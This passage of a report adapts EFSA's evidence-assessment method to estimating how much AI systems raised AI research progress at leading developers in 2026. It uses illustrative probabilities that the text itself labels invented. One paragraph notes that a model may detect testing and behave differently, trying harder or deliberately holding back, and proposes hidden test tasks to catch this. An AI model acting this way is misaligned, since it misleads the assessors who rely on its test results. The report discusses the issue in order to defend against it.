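In this example, removing line 3 doesn't change the most likely answer, but it cuts the probability of a factor of at least 1.5 from 28% to 13%. A government that would act only on a large effect needs to know that more than half of the support for one comes from people's guesses about themselves.

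The choice of w matters even more. The probability that the factor is at least 1.5 is 20% if w is always one third and 60% if w is always 1. Another survey of programmers would do little to narrow that range. The panel would learn more from evidence on how much a lack of computing power holds researchers back.

The panel should also record that more than half of the 22% for "below 1.1" comes from a single cell, which has a factor of 1.09. A slightly higher value for staff output would move that cell's 12 percentage points into the next range. A continuous simulation would avoid such jumps.

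The calculation also assumes that agents take no computing power away from experiments, which the panel can't check because it lacks data on spending. If agents used a tenth of the research computing power, the factor would fall by about 7% when w is one third, from 1.59 to 1.48. That would move another 8 points from the "1.5 to 2" range to the "1.1 to 1.5" range.

### The completed summary table

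The panel could fill in EFSA's table for the main question as follows. The annexes are hypothetical. Each smaller question would get its own table.

| Row | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | By what factor did AI systems raise the rate of AI research progress at OpenAI and Anthropic, on average, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the same staff and computing power without them? |
| Assemble: select evidence | Search under a dated protocol, with relevance criteria. Search log in annex A, exclusions in annex B. |
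| Assemble: lines of evidence | 1. Developers' activity records. 2. Trials and field studies. 3. Estimates of personal gains. 4. Performance on research tasks. 5. Economic model. All are complementary; lines 2 and 3 are standalone for the question about staff output. Missing: independent measurements and trials at a leading developer, and spending on agents. |
| Weigh: methods | Expert ratings of reliability and relevance on a three-point scale. Definitions in annex C. |
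| Weigh: results | Full ratings in annex C. The most relevant evidence has low reliability. |
| Integrate: methods | Formula for staff output, exponent for its effect on progress, and members' probabilities for both. Calculation and reasons in annex D. |
| Integrate: results (invented) | Below 1.1: 22%. From 1.1 to 1.5: 50%. From 1.5 to 2: 16%. 2 or more: 12%. These figures assume that agents take no computing power from experiments. |

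In a real assessment, the members would also adjust these probabilities for doubts the calculation leaves out, such as those raised by the excluded evidence, and record the adjustment.

### What is harder than in food safety

AI systems change while a panel studies them, whereas bisphenol A stayed the same throughout EFSA's assessment. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it nearly triples during a six-month assessment. Limiting the question to one quarter keeps the answer correct, but a government may still apply it to newer systems. The panel could add a row to the summary table with a warning such as "Do not use for decisions after 31 March 2027 without a review."

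An expiry date isn't enough by itself. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that new evidence, and not only the calendar, should trigger updates. They also wanted assessors to track the assumptions behind each estimate. The panel could do both in one register:

| Assumption | Support | Confidence | Review if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People tend to overestimate their gains from AI | METR's earlier research | Moderate | A trial at a leading developer compares estimates with measurements |
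| Large gains apply to less than half of staff work | Calculation from METR and He and colleagues | Low | A developer publishes time records or releases a much more capable model |
| w lies between one third and 1 | Share of development costs spent on salaries | Low | Developers publish their spending on staff, experiments and agents |

The best evidence on p and s is in the developers' internal logs, which are confidential because they contain commercial secrets. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, sharing a risk model's general insights widely but its detailed scenarios, parameters or structural components only with trusted technical bodies. The panel's formula contains no secrets, so the panel could publish it and ask an independent auditor to calculate p and s inside each company. The auditor would publish ranges and a description of the method. To avoid a conflict of interest,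 the panel shouldn't choose an auditor that also sells services to the developer.

Unlike a rat in a toxicity study, an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Jackson and colleagues list this among participants' concerns about test data, but don't estimate how often it happens. The panel also doesn't know which way it would bias line 4, since a model could try harder or hold back. Developers could mix unmarked test tasks into ordinary work and compare the results with those of the official test. If the results differ, the panel should lower the official test's reliability rating.

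A similar problem arises if AI models help to make the estimates. Because few people know both AI and the relevant risk, Murray and colleagues explore replacing human experts with language models, after checking the models' estimates against human ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the technology being assessed supplies the judgements. For this question, Claude would be estimating its own usefulness. If the panel tries the method, it should report the models' estimates separately and leave them out of its main result.

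The file also contains very few independent repetitions. For cadmium, EFSA pooled 35 studies of one marker. The AI panel has one study of a whole company and two trials by the same organisation. It can't repeat the entire assessment, but it can look for ways to check parts of it, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. The exponent w is the best candidate for such a check. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a developer randomly gives its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. To reduce the cost, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. If doubling a team's labour raised its progress by 26%, that would support a w of one third, while a doubling of progress would support a w of 1.

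### What the panel must document

This checklist combines EFSA's requirements with the additions for AI. Assessors can use it to plan their work, and critics to find what is missing.

1. Define the question
   - the exact question, the definition of each term and the possible answers;
   - the tree of smaller questions;
   - the date of the protocol, what members already knew then, and every later change with its reason.
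2. Assemble the evidence
   - where, when and how the panel searched;
   - saved copies of web pages, and the version of each preprint and AI system;
   - every exclusion, with its reason and the direction of the result;
   - the lines of evidence, whether each is standalone or complementary, and any data gaps;
   - who produced and paid for each piece, and their interests.
3. Weigh the evidence
   - the definition of each rating;
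   - separate ratings for reliability and relevance, each with a reason;
   - who or what graded each test, and whether people checked a sample;
   - any confidential evidence, who examined it and what they confirmed.
4. Integrate the evidence
   - the conceptual model, with its formula and the source of each input;
   - lines that share data, producers or judges;
   - each inconsistency, the explanations considered and how to test them;
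   - the members' probabilities, their reasons and the range of their views.
5. Analyse uncertainty and influence
   - the result without each line and without each producer, or with different values where removal would leave no answer;
   - the result with other reasonable methods and assumptions;
   - doubts that the panel could not quantify, and what it assumed about them.
6. Report and revise
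   - the summary table, with a probability for each possible answer;
   - the expiry date, the register of assumptions and the events that trigger a review;
   - the person responsible for watching for those events.
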